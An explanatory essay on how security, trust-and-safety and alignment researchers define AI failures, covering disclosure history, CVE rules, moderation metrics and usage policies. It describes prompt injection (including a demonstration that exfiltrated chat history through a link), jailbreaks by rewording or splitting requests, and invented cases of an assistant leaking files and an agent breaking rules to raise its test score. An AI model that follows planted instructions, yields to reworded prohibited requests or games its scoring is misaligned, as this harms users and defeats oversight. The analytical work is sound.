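# How the security and safety communities disagree about what counts as an AI failure

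## What "safety" and "security" mean here, and four cases to test them on

People who work on AI risks disagree about what counts as an AI failure. Security researchers look for a boundary that an attacker can break, trust and safety teams look for harm measured against a written policy, and alignment researchers look for a model acting against its developers' intentions. One group can treat an event as an emergency while another considers it someone else's responsibility. This affects which problems AI companies hear about, which ones they fix, and how fast.

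### Models, safeguards and the ways around them

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, as with ChatGPT and Claude. An agent is a language model with tools that let it read a mailbox, run code, open web pages or move files. It works through a task in many steps, often without a person approving each one. A chatbot's mistakes are confined to the text it writes, which can still do harm, but an agent can also send the wrong file or delete one that someone needs.

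A safeguard is anything that developers add to stop a model from doing harm. Some safeguards are part of the model itself. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method of refusal training, in which developers collect a large set of prohibited requests and adjust the model until it is less likely to comply with them. Others are classifiers, separate programs that read the user's request or the model's reply and block it if it looks harmful.

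A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. The user might present the request as fiction or split it into pieces that look innocent. A prompt injection is text that a third party plants in a web page or document and that makes a model act against the person using it. It works because the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. Qi and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger against Amazon's Q, an assistant for businesses. Planted text made the assistant produce a link that, if clicked, would have sent the user's chat history to an attacker's server.

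So the user carries out a jailbreak but is the victim of a prompt injection. In practice, people use the terms more loosely. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes an attacker who uses "prompt injection" to force a model past its own safety filters, which many others would call a jailbreak.

A flaw is any condition in an AI system that can lead to harm, with or without an attacker. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break the system's security, for example by reading data they aren't allowed to see. Lin and colleagues define a vulnerability in relation to an asset worth protecting and an adversary who wants to take or damage it, so a weakness that no adversary could exploit would not qualify. An incident is an event in which harm or a breach has happened.

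Lin and colleagues use the example of a medical model that misreads X-rays because of stray marks on the image. The model has a flaw from the day the hospital installs it. An incident occurs when a patient gets the wrong treatment, even though no attacker is involved. If a stranger could extract patient records from the same model, the hospital would also have a vulnerability, even if no one had ever tried.

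### Two kinds of safety and two kinds of security

Two quite different groups call their work "safety". Trust and safety is the profession that writes and enforces rules on harmful content and abuse for online services, and now for AI products. Its staff decide, for instance, what a chatbot may tell a teenager about dieting. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A standard worry in that field is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot whose goal is an environment free of messes, and which disables its own vision so that it finds none. No content policy covers the robot's behavior, and the chatbot's answer about dieting may involve no misalignment if it is what the developers wanted.

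The meaning of "AI safety" has also broadened over time. Lin and colleagues trace the phrase to discussions, prominent from the mid-2000s, about keeping hypothetical, highly capable machines beneficial to humanity. By 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science supported by the British government, also used it to cover the misuse of AI by criminals and propagandists. A person who says "safety" may therefore mean offensive text, a machine that escapes human control, or fraud, and listeners tend to assume the meaning used in their own field.

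"AI security" is ambiguous too. It can mean protecting a laboratory's model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers that the company puts around it. The likely thieves are foreign states, criminals and disloyal employees, and the defences are mostly those that any company with valuable secrets would use. AI security can also mean making the model itself hard to manipulate, whether by prompt injection, jailbreaks or poisoned training data (examples that an attacker inserts so that the model learns something harmful).

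A model whose weights are well protected from theft can still be manipulated, for example by an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email. Lin and colleagues count both protecting the weights and resisting manipulation as security, but the definition they quote from the *International AI Safety Report*, resilience to "technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks", fits the first better. The argument over what counts as a failure is mostly about manipulation, since hardly anyone would deny that a company has failed if someone steals its weights.

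### Two attempts to draw the line

For Qi and colleagues, safety work aims to protect the world from harm by an AI system, and security work aims to protect the system from malicious outsiders. Their safety examples are self-driving cars that hit pedestrians, toxic or misleading text and, in the longer term, AI that escapes human control. Under security they list the traditional concerns of information security: confidentiality (restricted data stays restricted), integrity (the system does its job and nobody has tampered with it) and availability (users can access the system when they need it). A safeguard can lose its integrity like any other part of a system, so Qi and colleagues can describe a successful jailbreak as a security failure even if, as critics of jailbreak research object, the answer would be of little practical use to a criminal.

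They treat the presence of an attacker as a separate question. Safety researchers have mostly studied accidents and security researchers have mostly studied attacks, and the two problems call for different mathematics. Let L(θ, x) be the harm that a model with settings θ does when it receives the input x. A researcher who worries about accidents chooses θ to minimize the average harm, E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from ordinary use. A researcher who worries about attackers chooses θ to minimize the maximum of L(θ, x) over every x that an attacker could send. In Qi and colleagues' illustration, an attacker who controls the input can trigger a fault every time, even if it would occur by chance only once in a million. Such a fault barely changes the average harm but may determine the maximum.

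This partly explains why the two camps misunderstand each other when they discuss the same safeguard. Security researchers tend to dismiss a defence once a single attack succeeds. Qi and colleagues point out that refusal training and filters reduce accidental harm even though determined attackers get round them, and that it makes sense to judge them separately on accidents and on attacks. Sometimes a developer cannot do well on both. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it can resist them, has made models harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary inputs.

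Qi and colleagues worry most about work that falls between "safety" and "security". They note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries. They also searched the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never about the security of the AI itself. Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have one word for both ideas, and negotiators on nuclear risk had to specify which they meant. A word count is weak evidence of what a company does, but the funding rule shows that the definition of a term can determine who gets research money.

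Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes" and security as its resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To guard against noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message. Bob computes it again, and if the numbers differ, he knows that the text has been corrupted. The checksum catches accidental changes but doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message deliberately and computes a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key known only to her and Bob.

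Both papers agree that safety requires security in many cases, because an attacker can switch off an unsecured safety measure. Lin and colleagues add that a safety problem can also weaken security, since a propagandist can exploit a known bias in a model.

The two papers differ on deliberate misuse. If a fraudster wants a model to write scam letters, Qi and colleagues treat the letters as a safety matter because the harm lands on the outside world, and security's role is to protect the safeguard that should have stopped them. Lin and colleagues treat preventing intentional misuse as a security matter, because the fraudster means harm. The papers also differ in their aims. Qi and colleagues offer what they call a middle-ground framework. They accept that communities will keep defining the words differently, and ask only that risk managers cover both sets of goals. Lin and colleagues want researchers,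 funders and lawmakers to adopt their boundary between safety and security.

A test based on intent is easier to state than one based on what is being protected, and probably easier to write into law, but it is harder to apply when nobody can establish the intent. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area when people feed a chatbot provocative material out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. Neither paper gives the work of trust and safety teams a separate category; both put toxic text and runaway machines under the same heading. The adversaries that Lin and colleagues name are all people or organisations. They put a model with misaligned objectives under unintended harm, alongside software bugs, which leaves open how to classify a model that works around its developers' defences much as an intruder would.

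### Governments change the labels

Two governments have since renamed their AI safety institutes. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle added that its work would not change. Ten days later, in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described the name as a better fit for what the team had always done, and also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves".

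The British relabelling thus did not follow the boundaries between the professions. Trust and safety teams routinely handle fraud and child abuse imagery, and alignment researchers study risk from the models themselves, but the government now puts all of these under "security". Bias, which Lin and colleagues class as a safety problem, went to other parts of government. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as helping governments to understand the risks of advanced AI, without using the word "safety" or "security".

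In Washington, the stated reasons were about regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised they would no longer hold innovators back. The centre's tasks nevertheless included testing for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks and searching for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems.

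The American body has since changed its name again. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) and PBS News' *AP sources* (November 2026) call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The likely cause is an executive order of 29 September. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI.

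### Four cases

Definitions this unsettled are easier to compare on particular events. The four below are invented, and deliberately plain.

1. *Leaked files.* An employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains hidden text that tells the assistant to send private documents to an outside address. The assistant sends them, and the employee notices nothing.

2. *Dangerous answer.* A user asks a model for help with an attack, and the model refuses. The user rewords the request over several messages until the model helps.

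3. *Distressed user.* A person in a mental health crisis talks to a chatbot for hours, and its replies encourage the person towards self-harm. Nobody has planted any text, and the person has not tried to trick the chatbot.

4. *Cheating agent.* A company gives an agent a legitimate programming task, with rules to follow and an automatic test that scores the result. The agent breaks the rules to get a higher score, though nobody has asked it to and nobody is attacking it.

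## The security view: a failure is a boundary an attacker can break

Security researchers have argued for decades about what counts as a failure and who should be told about it. Their current rules are a compromise between the people who find weaknesses in software and the companies that sell it.

### How disclosure got its rules

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since it opened in 1988 (*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, 2017). According to the security specialist Bruce Schneier's *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), people at first sent their findings to CERT, whose staff checked them, alerted the vendor (the company that made the software) and published the details only once a fix was ready. Researchers gave up control over publication, but vendors gave up almost nothing and had no deadline,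 so they left many holes open for years. Some vendors threatened the people who had found them.

In the 1990s some researchers turned to full disclosure, which meant publishing everything they knew about a flaw, often including working attack code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Goerzen and Coleman explain in *Hacking Security* that vendors who received private warnings tended to dismiss the flaws as "theoretical", and that hackers set out to remove that excuse. A group called Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, a tool for controlling other people's Windows machines remotely. Vendors could no longer control when a flaw became public, but criminals could now learn of it on the same day as everyone else.

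*It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) made the vendors' case against publishing instructions for attacks. Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, wrote it after a year of destructive worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. All five worms he named exploited weaknesses for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code. Publication hadn't pushed users to protect themselves either, since few had installed the patches, some of which had been available for as much as a year. Culp added that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works.

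Culp compared publishing a weakness to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Levy (2001), a long-time moderator of Bugtraq, answered that the cinema was on fire. Schneier also objected that Culp was assuming researchers are the first to find the weaknesses they publish, when attackers have sometimes known about them for months or years.

Schneier also offered a way to state the disagreement. If D(t) is the danger from a vulnerability at time t, the total exposure is the area under the curve, ∫D(t)dt. Danger rises when someone finds the weakness and again as word spreads, then jumps by orders of magnitude when somebody writes an automatic tool that unskilled people can use. It falls after the patch, though never to zero, because many people don't install it. Supporters of secrecy want to keep the curve low, while supporters of publication want to make it short. Neither Schneier nor Culp measured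 the whole area, but the worms Culp cited are good evidence that published code raises the peak, and the years of unfixed holes under CERT's early system are good evidence that secrecy lengthens the tail.

In practice the two sides compromised on coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor first, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. By 2001 CERT was giving vendors 45 days. Schneier favoured a few weeks' notice, and thought it irresponsible and possibly criminal to distribute easy-to-use attack tools. Weld Pond, a member of the hacker group L0pht, reported that Microsoft and Lotus had recently produced fixes in two weeks, so it made sense to tell them first. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), Schneier argued that vendors cooperate only because the researcher can still publish. A vulnerability hurts users far more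 than the company, so the company otherwise has little reason to spend money on a fix.

Later institutions made the terms more predictable. Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, gives every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and then normally publishes it whether or not a patch exists. The researcher gives up immediate publication, but the vendor can no longer delay it indefinitely. Two international standards cover the vendor's work, ISO/IEC 29147 for receiving reports and publishing advisories and ISO/IEC 30111 for investigating and fixing the problem. Companies that run bug bounty programmes invite strangers to attack their products and pay them for the flaws they find. In return, the researchers accept rules on what they may test and, usually, on when they may disclose what they find. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its browser in 1995,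 and Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* credits hackers with helping to pioneer such programmes.

None of this works well if people can't tell whether they are discussing the same weakness. Mann and Christey, who worked at the non-profit research company MITRE, ran into this problem when they tried to combine security tools from several makers. One tool listed a file-sharing weakness as "nfs-guess", another called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and a CERT advisory covered it under a third title along with other problems. Their paper, *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (1999), proposed a public list that would give each vulnerability one name, link the existing databases "and nothing more". The list, called CVE, opened in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. CVE identifies vulnerabilities, while other systems, such as the CVSS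 score, rate their severity. The drawback for vendors is a numbered public record of the holes in their products, although many of them now assign the numbers themselves.

### Thinking like an attacker

The institutions depend on a habit of thought that Schneier described in *The Security Mindset* (2008). He and a friend once opened an ant farm, a toy that came with a card to send off for the ants. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. Similarly, SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, made him think of painting it on someone else's and calling the police.

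According to Schneier, engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how someone could make them fail. For example, a student in a University of Washington course collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and she wondered who else could collect a car that way. Schneier thinks this habit is much harder to teach than cryptography.

In the comments under the essay, several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One commenter, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly study failures with no intelligence behind them, such as floods and lightning, whereas security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. He conceded that accidents are often far more likely, and that it can be wiser to listen to the engineer. His distinction matches the one Qi and colleagues drew between average harm and the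 worst harm an attacker could cause.

A security researcher who reports a failure therefore makes several assumptions. The attacker will adapt and look for another route when one is closed. The system has a boundary that its owner has stated or plainly intended, usually concerning confidentiality, integrity or availability. Someone else can repeat the demonstration, and the owner can repair the fault. Finally, the researcher believes that publication will help defenders more than attackers. Schneier defended that belief from the industry's history, without figures. But he opposed publishing vulnerabilities in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when nobody could easily fix them and an attack would do serious harm.

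### The case for treating AI the same way

The security community's definition of a vulnerability can include more than programming mistakes. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". If a stranger can read a company's private files, the company has lost confidentiality, whether the cause was a coding error or an instruction that a model followed. A security researcher can establish that the files got out without a theory of how the model works or an opinion about what it "wanted".

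Mann and Christey also argued that a list can be useful before there is a theory to organize it. Chemists had a useful list of 33 elements more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in his periodic table. By their reasoning, people who disagree about why AI systems fail could still agree to record the failures.

A developer who can't reproduce a failure will struggle to find its cause and can't tell whether a fix has worked. Schneier argued that demonstration code is the only way to verify a patch, and that vendors call a weakness theoretical until they see such code. Reproducing failures is harder with language models because the same prompt can produce different replies, but a researcher can report a success rate. Even a low rate may be serious. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each attempt and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has a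 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of succeeding at least once.

The argument about incentives also applies to AI. When an assistant leaks a customer's documents, the customer suffers most of the damage but can't inspect the model and has to rely on what the developer discloses. Schneier described buyers in that position in 2001. The researcher Niels Ferguson had found a flaw in Intel's video encryption but feared prosecution if he published it. Intel called the break theoretical, and buyers had to decide whether to trust Ferguson or Intel.

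### Doubts from inside the field

Some security specialists think that machine learning breaks the assumptions behind this system. In *Securing AI* (2022), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared disclosure policies with typical attacks on machine learning. It found that patches often only partly fix a vulnerability, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. Vendors may be unable or unwilling to apply them, leaving users permanently vulnerable, like people who still run Windows XP. A system that adapts to its user may have a weakness that no other copy shares. CSET also judged that attacks on machine learning were brittle, often failed, and were more useful as warnings than as weapons.

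CSET concluded that users would have to do more of the defending, and that researchers should inform them as well as the vendor. Its judgement about brittle attacks has held up poorly. CSET had in mind obstacles such as changing light and noisy data, which can spoil an attack on a camera but don't affect text in an email. In the demonstration against Amazon's assistant that Qi and colleagues cite, planted text alone produced the malicious link, though the user still had to click on it.

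The CERT Coordination Center's staff ran into a different difficulty when they published a notice that attackers can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. They couldn't work out whom to contact, because the people who devised the method hadn't put it into the products, and there was no easy way to tell which products used it.

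Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mind the Gap*, go further and call the attempt to adapt existing reporting methods "doomed to fail". A CVE entry usually describes a particular mistake in a particular product, whereas the best-known attacks on AI work against almost any model. Defenders learn little from hearing that one more model is vulnerable, so Bieringer and colleagues would rather collect evidence of which weaknesses attackers use. They also expect far more incidents, because an attacker can vary the input endlessly and each variant may succeed or fail separately. A process in which engineers, lawyers and press officers discuss every report would soon be overwhelmed. In July, participants already reported sharply higher workloads, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

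The investigation differs too. The cause may lie in the training data, in weights that a developer took from another company, or in the code, and it may be impossible to prove which. Companies also keep their models confidential, so outsiders can't always check a report. How much an error matters depends on where the model is used. An attacker who makes a vision system confuse red with green does little harm at a supermarket checkout but may cause a self-driving car to crash. Bieringer and colleagues expect agents to make most of these problems worse, since agents act in more settings and may combine several models.

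NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that individual models usually shouldn't get their own CVE numbers, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load them. Reporting the problem there makes someone responsible for it and often allows a workable fix. The maker of an email assistant, for example, can stop it from sending files to unknown addresses even if the model is still easy to manipulate. The security community's companion list of weakness types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), already has an entry for software that builds prompts carelessly, with a warning that jailbreaks may have a different root cause. But under NVIDIA's approach, the model's own susceptibility to manipulation, which every application using it inherits, may never get a CVE entry.

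Another answer is that ordinary software never met the ideal either. Culp complained in 2001 that people ignored patches, and CERT's guide describes internet-connected devices that owners must physically replace to remove a flaw. Coordinated disclosure remained in use despite both problems, but it works less well when no adequate fix exists by the deadline, a case close to the exception Schneier made for air traffic control.

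Bieringer and colleagues' remedies keep much of the old system. They suggest that companies share harmful inputs in batches to give developers time to prepare. If a company can't reveal its model, investigators could demonstrate the same cause on a public one. An independent, trusted body would receive and verify reports and control access to sensitive details. CERT did much of that from 1988. Calling the old system "doomed to fail" seems too strong, but Bieringer and colleagues' evidence does support changing what researchers report and how quickly they publish it.

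### The four cases

*Leaked files* is a failure on any version of the security view because an outsider planted the text, private documents left the company, and a researcher could repeat the attack with harmless files. It doesn't matter that the employee noticed nothing or that the assistant was following instructions. The remaining argument is over whether the model's developer or the assistant's maker should fix it.

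The security field is divided on *Dangerous answer*. There is an adversary, and the user has got past a safeguard that the developer put in place. But the user has gained no access to anybody's data or account, and under the CVE rules a behaviour with no security impact is normally not a vulnerability. The rules also normally exclude the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection", unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific hole. That exclusion doesn't mention language models, but it arguably covers refusal training and classifiers. Under another rule, however, if the supplier (here, the developer) decides that its product has a vulnerability, those who assign CVE numbers should generally agree.

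*Distressed user* is not a security failure, however badly it ends, because nobody attacked the chatbot and no protected boundary was broken. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told a security conference in 2019 that the field had an enormous blind spot for harm that breaks no boundary. Goerzen and Coleman report that he drew a triangle with information security as its small tip and "abuse", harm done through the technically correct use of a product, as its broad base. Even that category covers only cases where someone misuses the product, and nobody did here.

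Whether *Cheating agent* counts as a security failure depends on which rules the agent broke. If it opened a file of test answers that the company had meant to keep from it, the weak file permissions are a vulnerability, because a human intruder could use them too. If the agent was allowed to do everything it did and only ignored a written instruction about how to do the task, a security researcher would probably find nothing to report. Still, the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* that the difficulty of security comes less from the adversary than from optimization, a search that pushes a system into states its designers never imagined. An agent trying many ways to raise its score may carry out such a search without any malice. That is a good reason to build the company's controls as if the agent were an intruder, but cheating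 within those controls is still not a security breach.

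## The trust and safety view: a failure is harm measured against a written policy

Trust and safety teams deal daily with the abuse at the broad base of Stamos's triangle. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, quote a definition of the field as the study of how people abuse the internet to hurt others, "often using products the way they are designed to work". A romance fraudster writes ordinary messages from an ordinary account, and may not break any boundary. The company therefore has to write down what it won't allow, and then estimate how much of it is happening.

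### How moderation became a profession

In December 2006, soon after Google bought YouTube, two videos of Saddam Hussein's execution appeared on the site, one of the hanging and one of the corpse in a morgue. Both broke YouTube's rules on violence. Nicole Wong, the Google lawyer in charge of those rules, kept the hanging video for its historical value and removed the morgue video. The next year her team took down a video of four men beating a prisoner, then restored it after journalists and protesters explained that an Egyptian human rights activist had posted it to expose the police.

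Decisions like these gradually produced rulebooks. In 2009, five years after the site opened, Facebook set up a team of about twelve people to specialise in moderation. The first draft of its internal rules was roughly 15,000 words long, and moderators used internal rules well before the company published any.

As the volume of posts grew, companies also paid outside contractors to review them. Shulruff and Menking summarise research by Tarleton Gillespie and Sarah Roberts, which found that the material could traumatise these workers and that quotas, low pay and poor support made the trauma worse. Most people in trust and safety, however, write policies, investigate abuse, build tools or deal with the law rather than moderate posts.

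Maxim, Parecki and Cornett write in *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year*, an account of the work at the video-call company Zoom, that trust and safety teams are "most often born in a crisis". One early Zoom employee recalled being the team's only member in the spring of 2020 and wondering what would happen if they fell ill.

Companies kept their methods confidential, so they had difficulty learning from one another and lawmakers didn't know how moderation worked. In 2017, a draft of FOSTA, an American law on online sex trafficking, stunned the law professor Eric Goldman because its drafters clearly didn't know how internet companies moderated content. Goldman's *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)* traces the association partly to that episode and to a series of conferences where practitioners discussed their work in public. The association opened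 in June 2020. TSPA's *New organizations dedicated to online trust and safety* (2020) promised career advice, help with writing policies and workshops on employees' mental health. A sister foundation started with $2 million from Cognizant, an outsourcing company that had supplied moderators to Facebook.

Shulruff and Menking doubt that trust and safety is fully a profession yet, because it requires no particular degree, training or licence. But it has a fairly settled way of working and a shared vocabulary, which was incorporated into an international standard in 2025.

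### From a rule to a rate

The work begins with a written policy, such as a ban on using a chatbot to promote eating disorders. The team then divides the policy into classes of violation. A request for ways to hide purging from a parent is a violation, while a parent's question about warning signs is not. Several reviewers use these definitions to label the same sample of real conversations. If they often disagree, the policy is probably unclear and the team rewrites it.

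The team can use the labels to estimate prevalence, the share of all conversations (or views, or users) in which the harm appears. If reviewers find k violations in a random sample of n conversations, the estimate is p = k/n, with a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). If they find 10 in a sample of 100,000, the estimated prevalence is 0.01%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.004% to 0.016%. A service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 1,000 violations daily, though the true number could plausibly be between 400 and 1,600. To measure rare harms precisely, the team therefore has to label a very large sample, or sample suspicious-looking conversations at a higher rate and correct the estimate for it.

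Enforcement also introduces errors. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of those 1,000 violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent conversations. It catches 950 violations, misses 50 and flags about 10,000 innocent conversations, so more than nine in ten of its flags are mistakes. The team can raise the threshold and miss more violations, or lower it and flag more innocent conversations. Users can appeal decisions they think are wrong. The team uses the appeals, and any new abuse it has found, to revise the policy, and then measures again.

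People who work this way already know that the failure rate is above zero, so they learn nothing new from a screenshot of one terrible answer. They want to know whether the rate is rising, whom the failures affect, and what drawbacks reducing them would have for everyone else.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek makes the fullest argument for judging moderation this way in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). Much of the scholarship had pictured moderation as a kind of court, where moderators apply rules to one post at a time and users can appeal. Douek argues that correcting individual errors is not enough, and that regulators should look at the decisions a company makes before any particular case arises. Setting the classifier's threshold in the example above is one such decision, and it determines the outcome for thousands of people a day. An appeal can restore one person's account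 without changing the threshold.

Another legal scholar, Kate Klonick, doubted that this was so new. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), she pointed out that the "standard picture" Douek called outdated was only about five years old, and argued that labelling some things "systemic" does not amount to systems thinking. Individual cases still matter to the system. YouTube learned from complaints about one video that its violence rule could silence a human rights activist. An average can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group, such as speakers of a language that few reviewers know.

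### The method moves into AI companies

Makers of language models have adopted much of this approach. The *Usage Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has been in force since 12 November. It lists prohibited uses under headings much like a social network's, including child safety, hateful behaviour, fraud and disinformation. It also prohibits uses that matter more for a capable model, such as developing weapons and breaking into computers. Businesses that use Claude for advice in high-risk areas, such as medicine or law, must have a qualified person review the advice and disclose that AI was involved.

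Refusal training and classifiers are the first layers of policy enforcement. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule, thereby admitting that the classifiers produce false alarms. Staff can also warn users, limit their access or ban them.

Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half. Appeals rose from 35,000 to 52,000, and in both periods the number of bans Anthropic reversed was about 3% of the number appealed. The company may have gained users or become better at catching offenders, so the increase in bans doesn't show that misuse doubled. Because most banned users never appealed, the 3% is not the error rate for all bans.

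Anthropic's reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material rose from 613 to 5,005 between the two periods, but at least part of that eightfold rise may reflect better detection. Anthropic described only hash-matching, which recognises known images, in the first period and had added classifiers by the second. All of these figures count what the company did. Measuring prevalence would require a random sample of the conversations nobody had flagged.

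Companies also publish reports on malicious use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyber operations and fraud. In each case, they stopped the activity, used what they learned to strengthen safeguards and, where appropriate, told the authorities and other companies. Anthropic notes that it chose the most notable cases and that they "aren't typical misuse", so readers can't infer from them how common any kind of abuse is.

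Findings of misuse can lead to policy revisions. Investigators found state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathered the rules against this, previously scattered over several sections, into a single section on deceptive campaigns. One clause now covers people who set up supposedly independent websites so that search engines and AI systems will repeat their claims.

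### The case for judging by harm

Trust and safety people can fairly claim to study the failures most users are likely to meet. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice, or loses savings to a fraudster who used a model to polish his messages, is harmed without anyone exploiting a vulnerability. No published count shows what share of AI harm happens this way, but ordinary use takes no special skill, and hundreds of millions of people use AI products.

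Investigators can often infer little about a user's intent from content alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation in which scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money that their victims had already lost to fraud. The scammers asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for fake bar association membership cards, but most often they asked it to translate messages to and from their targets. An honest law firm with foreign clients would make the same request. The investigators could recognise the scam only by looking at the accounts together, along with the fake websites and the FBI's warnings.

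Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports on a supposed research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control through an invented person. The centre recruited local staff, who apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing its purpose. A test based on intent, like the one Lin and colleagues proposed, would give different answers for the employees and their managers, although both contributed to the same campaign.

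Whether material is harmful also depends on context. Cory Doctorow's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (Pluralistic, 2022) collects cases in which platforms got this wrong. One removed history videos during a purge of Holocaust denial, and another took down a picture of Captain America punching a Nazi because it showed a Nazi. A chatbot faces the same problem when someone asks how a poison works, because the user could be a novelist, a worried parent or a murderer.

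These difficulties affect how researchers should measure jailbreaks. Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of supposedly prohibited requests that a model answers when someone attacks it. The abstract of *How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 workshop talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that many safety benchmarks don't match what recent industry policies require. Developers have moved away from judgmental refusals, so a newer model may, for example, give a factual answer about drug use that an older benchmark counts as a successful attack. The researcher then reports a broken safeguard even though the model has done what its developer's policy allows.

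The speaker also complained that researchers had focused too much on computer-optimized attacks and mostly ignored attacks by people who keep talking to a model over several turns. The speaker accepted that studying the worst case is useful, but said researchers should check whether the jailbreaks they find matter for real safety. The abstract doesn't give figures on how many benchmarks have this mismatch, so it justifies checking what a success rate counts but not dismissing high rates.

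### Who writes the rule

The obvious objection is that the company writes the policy, enforces it and counts the violations, so it can reduce its failure rate by changing what counts as a violation. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, noted that the November policy also dropped a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and removed journalism from the list of high-risk uses. There may be good reasons for both changes, but a political campaign that broke the targeting rule on 11 November could do some of the same things a day later without being counted as a violation. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

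Shulruff and Menking cite an earlier study, based partly on 64 interviews, whose author concluded that trust and safety staff mainly protect their companies. The 47 people Shulruff and Menking interviewed said they wanted to protect users. The two findings are compatible because these interviewees also described having responsibility with limited autonomy, so the people who run the business may still overrule employees who sincerely want to protect users.

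Defenders of the method can reply that security has the same problem. The owner of a system also decides who may read which files, and the CVE rules define some vulnerabilities by reference to a security policy. A published policy at least gives critics specific rules to dispute, and Rijo could report what Anthropic had relaxed because the company publishes its rules. Without such a policy, a company would decide each case by instinct. According to a summary, Lawfare's *Content Moderation’s Legalism Problem* (2023) agrees with Douek and other critics that platforms must do better than "trust us, we know it when we see it", but warns that the demand is double-edged. Regulators have also begun to ask for more, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to report on moderation, enforcement and complaints for some features of its chatbot.

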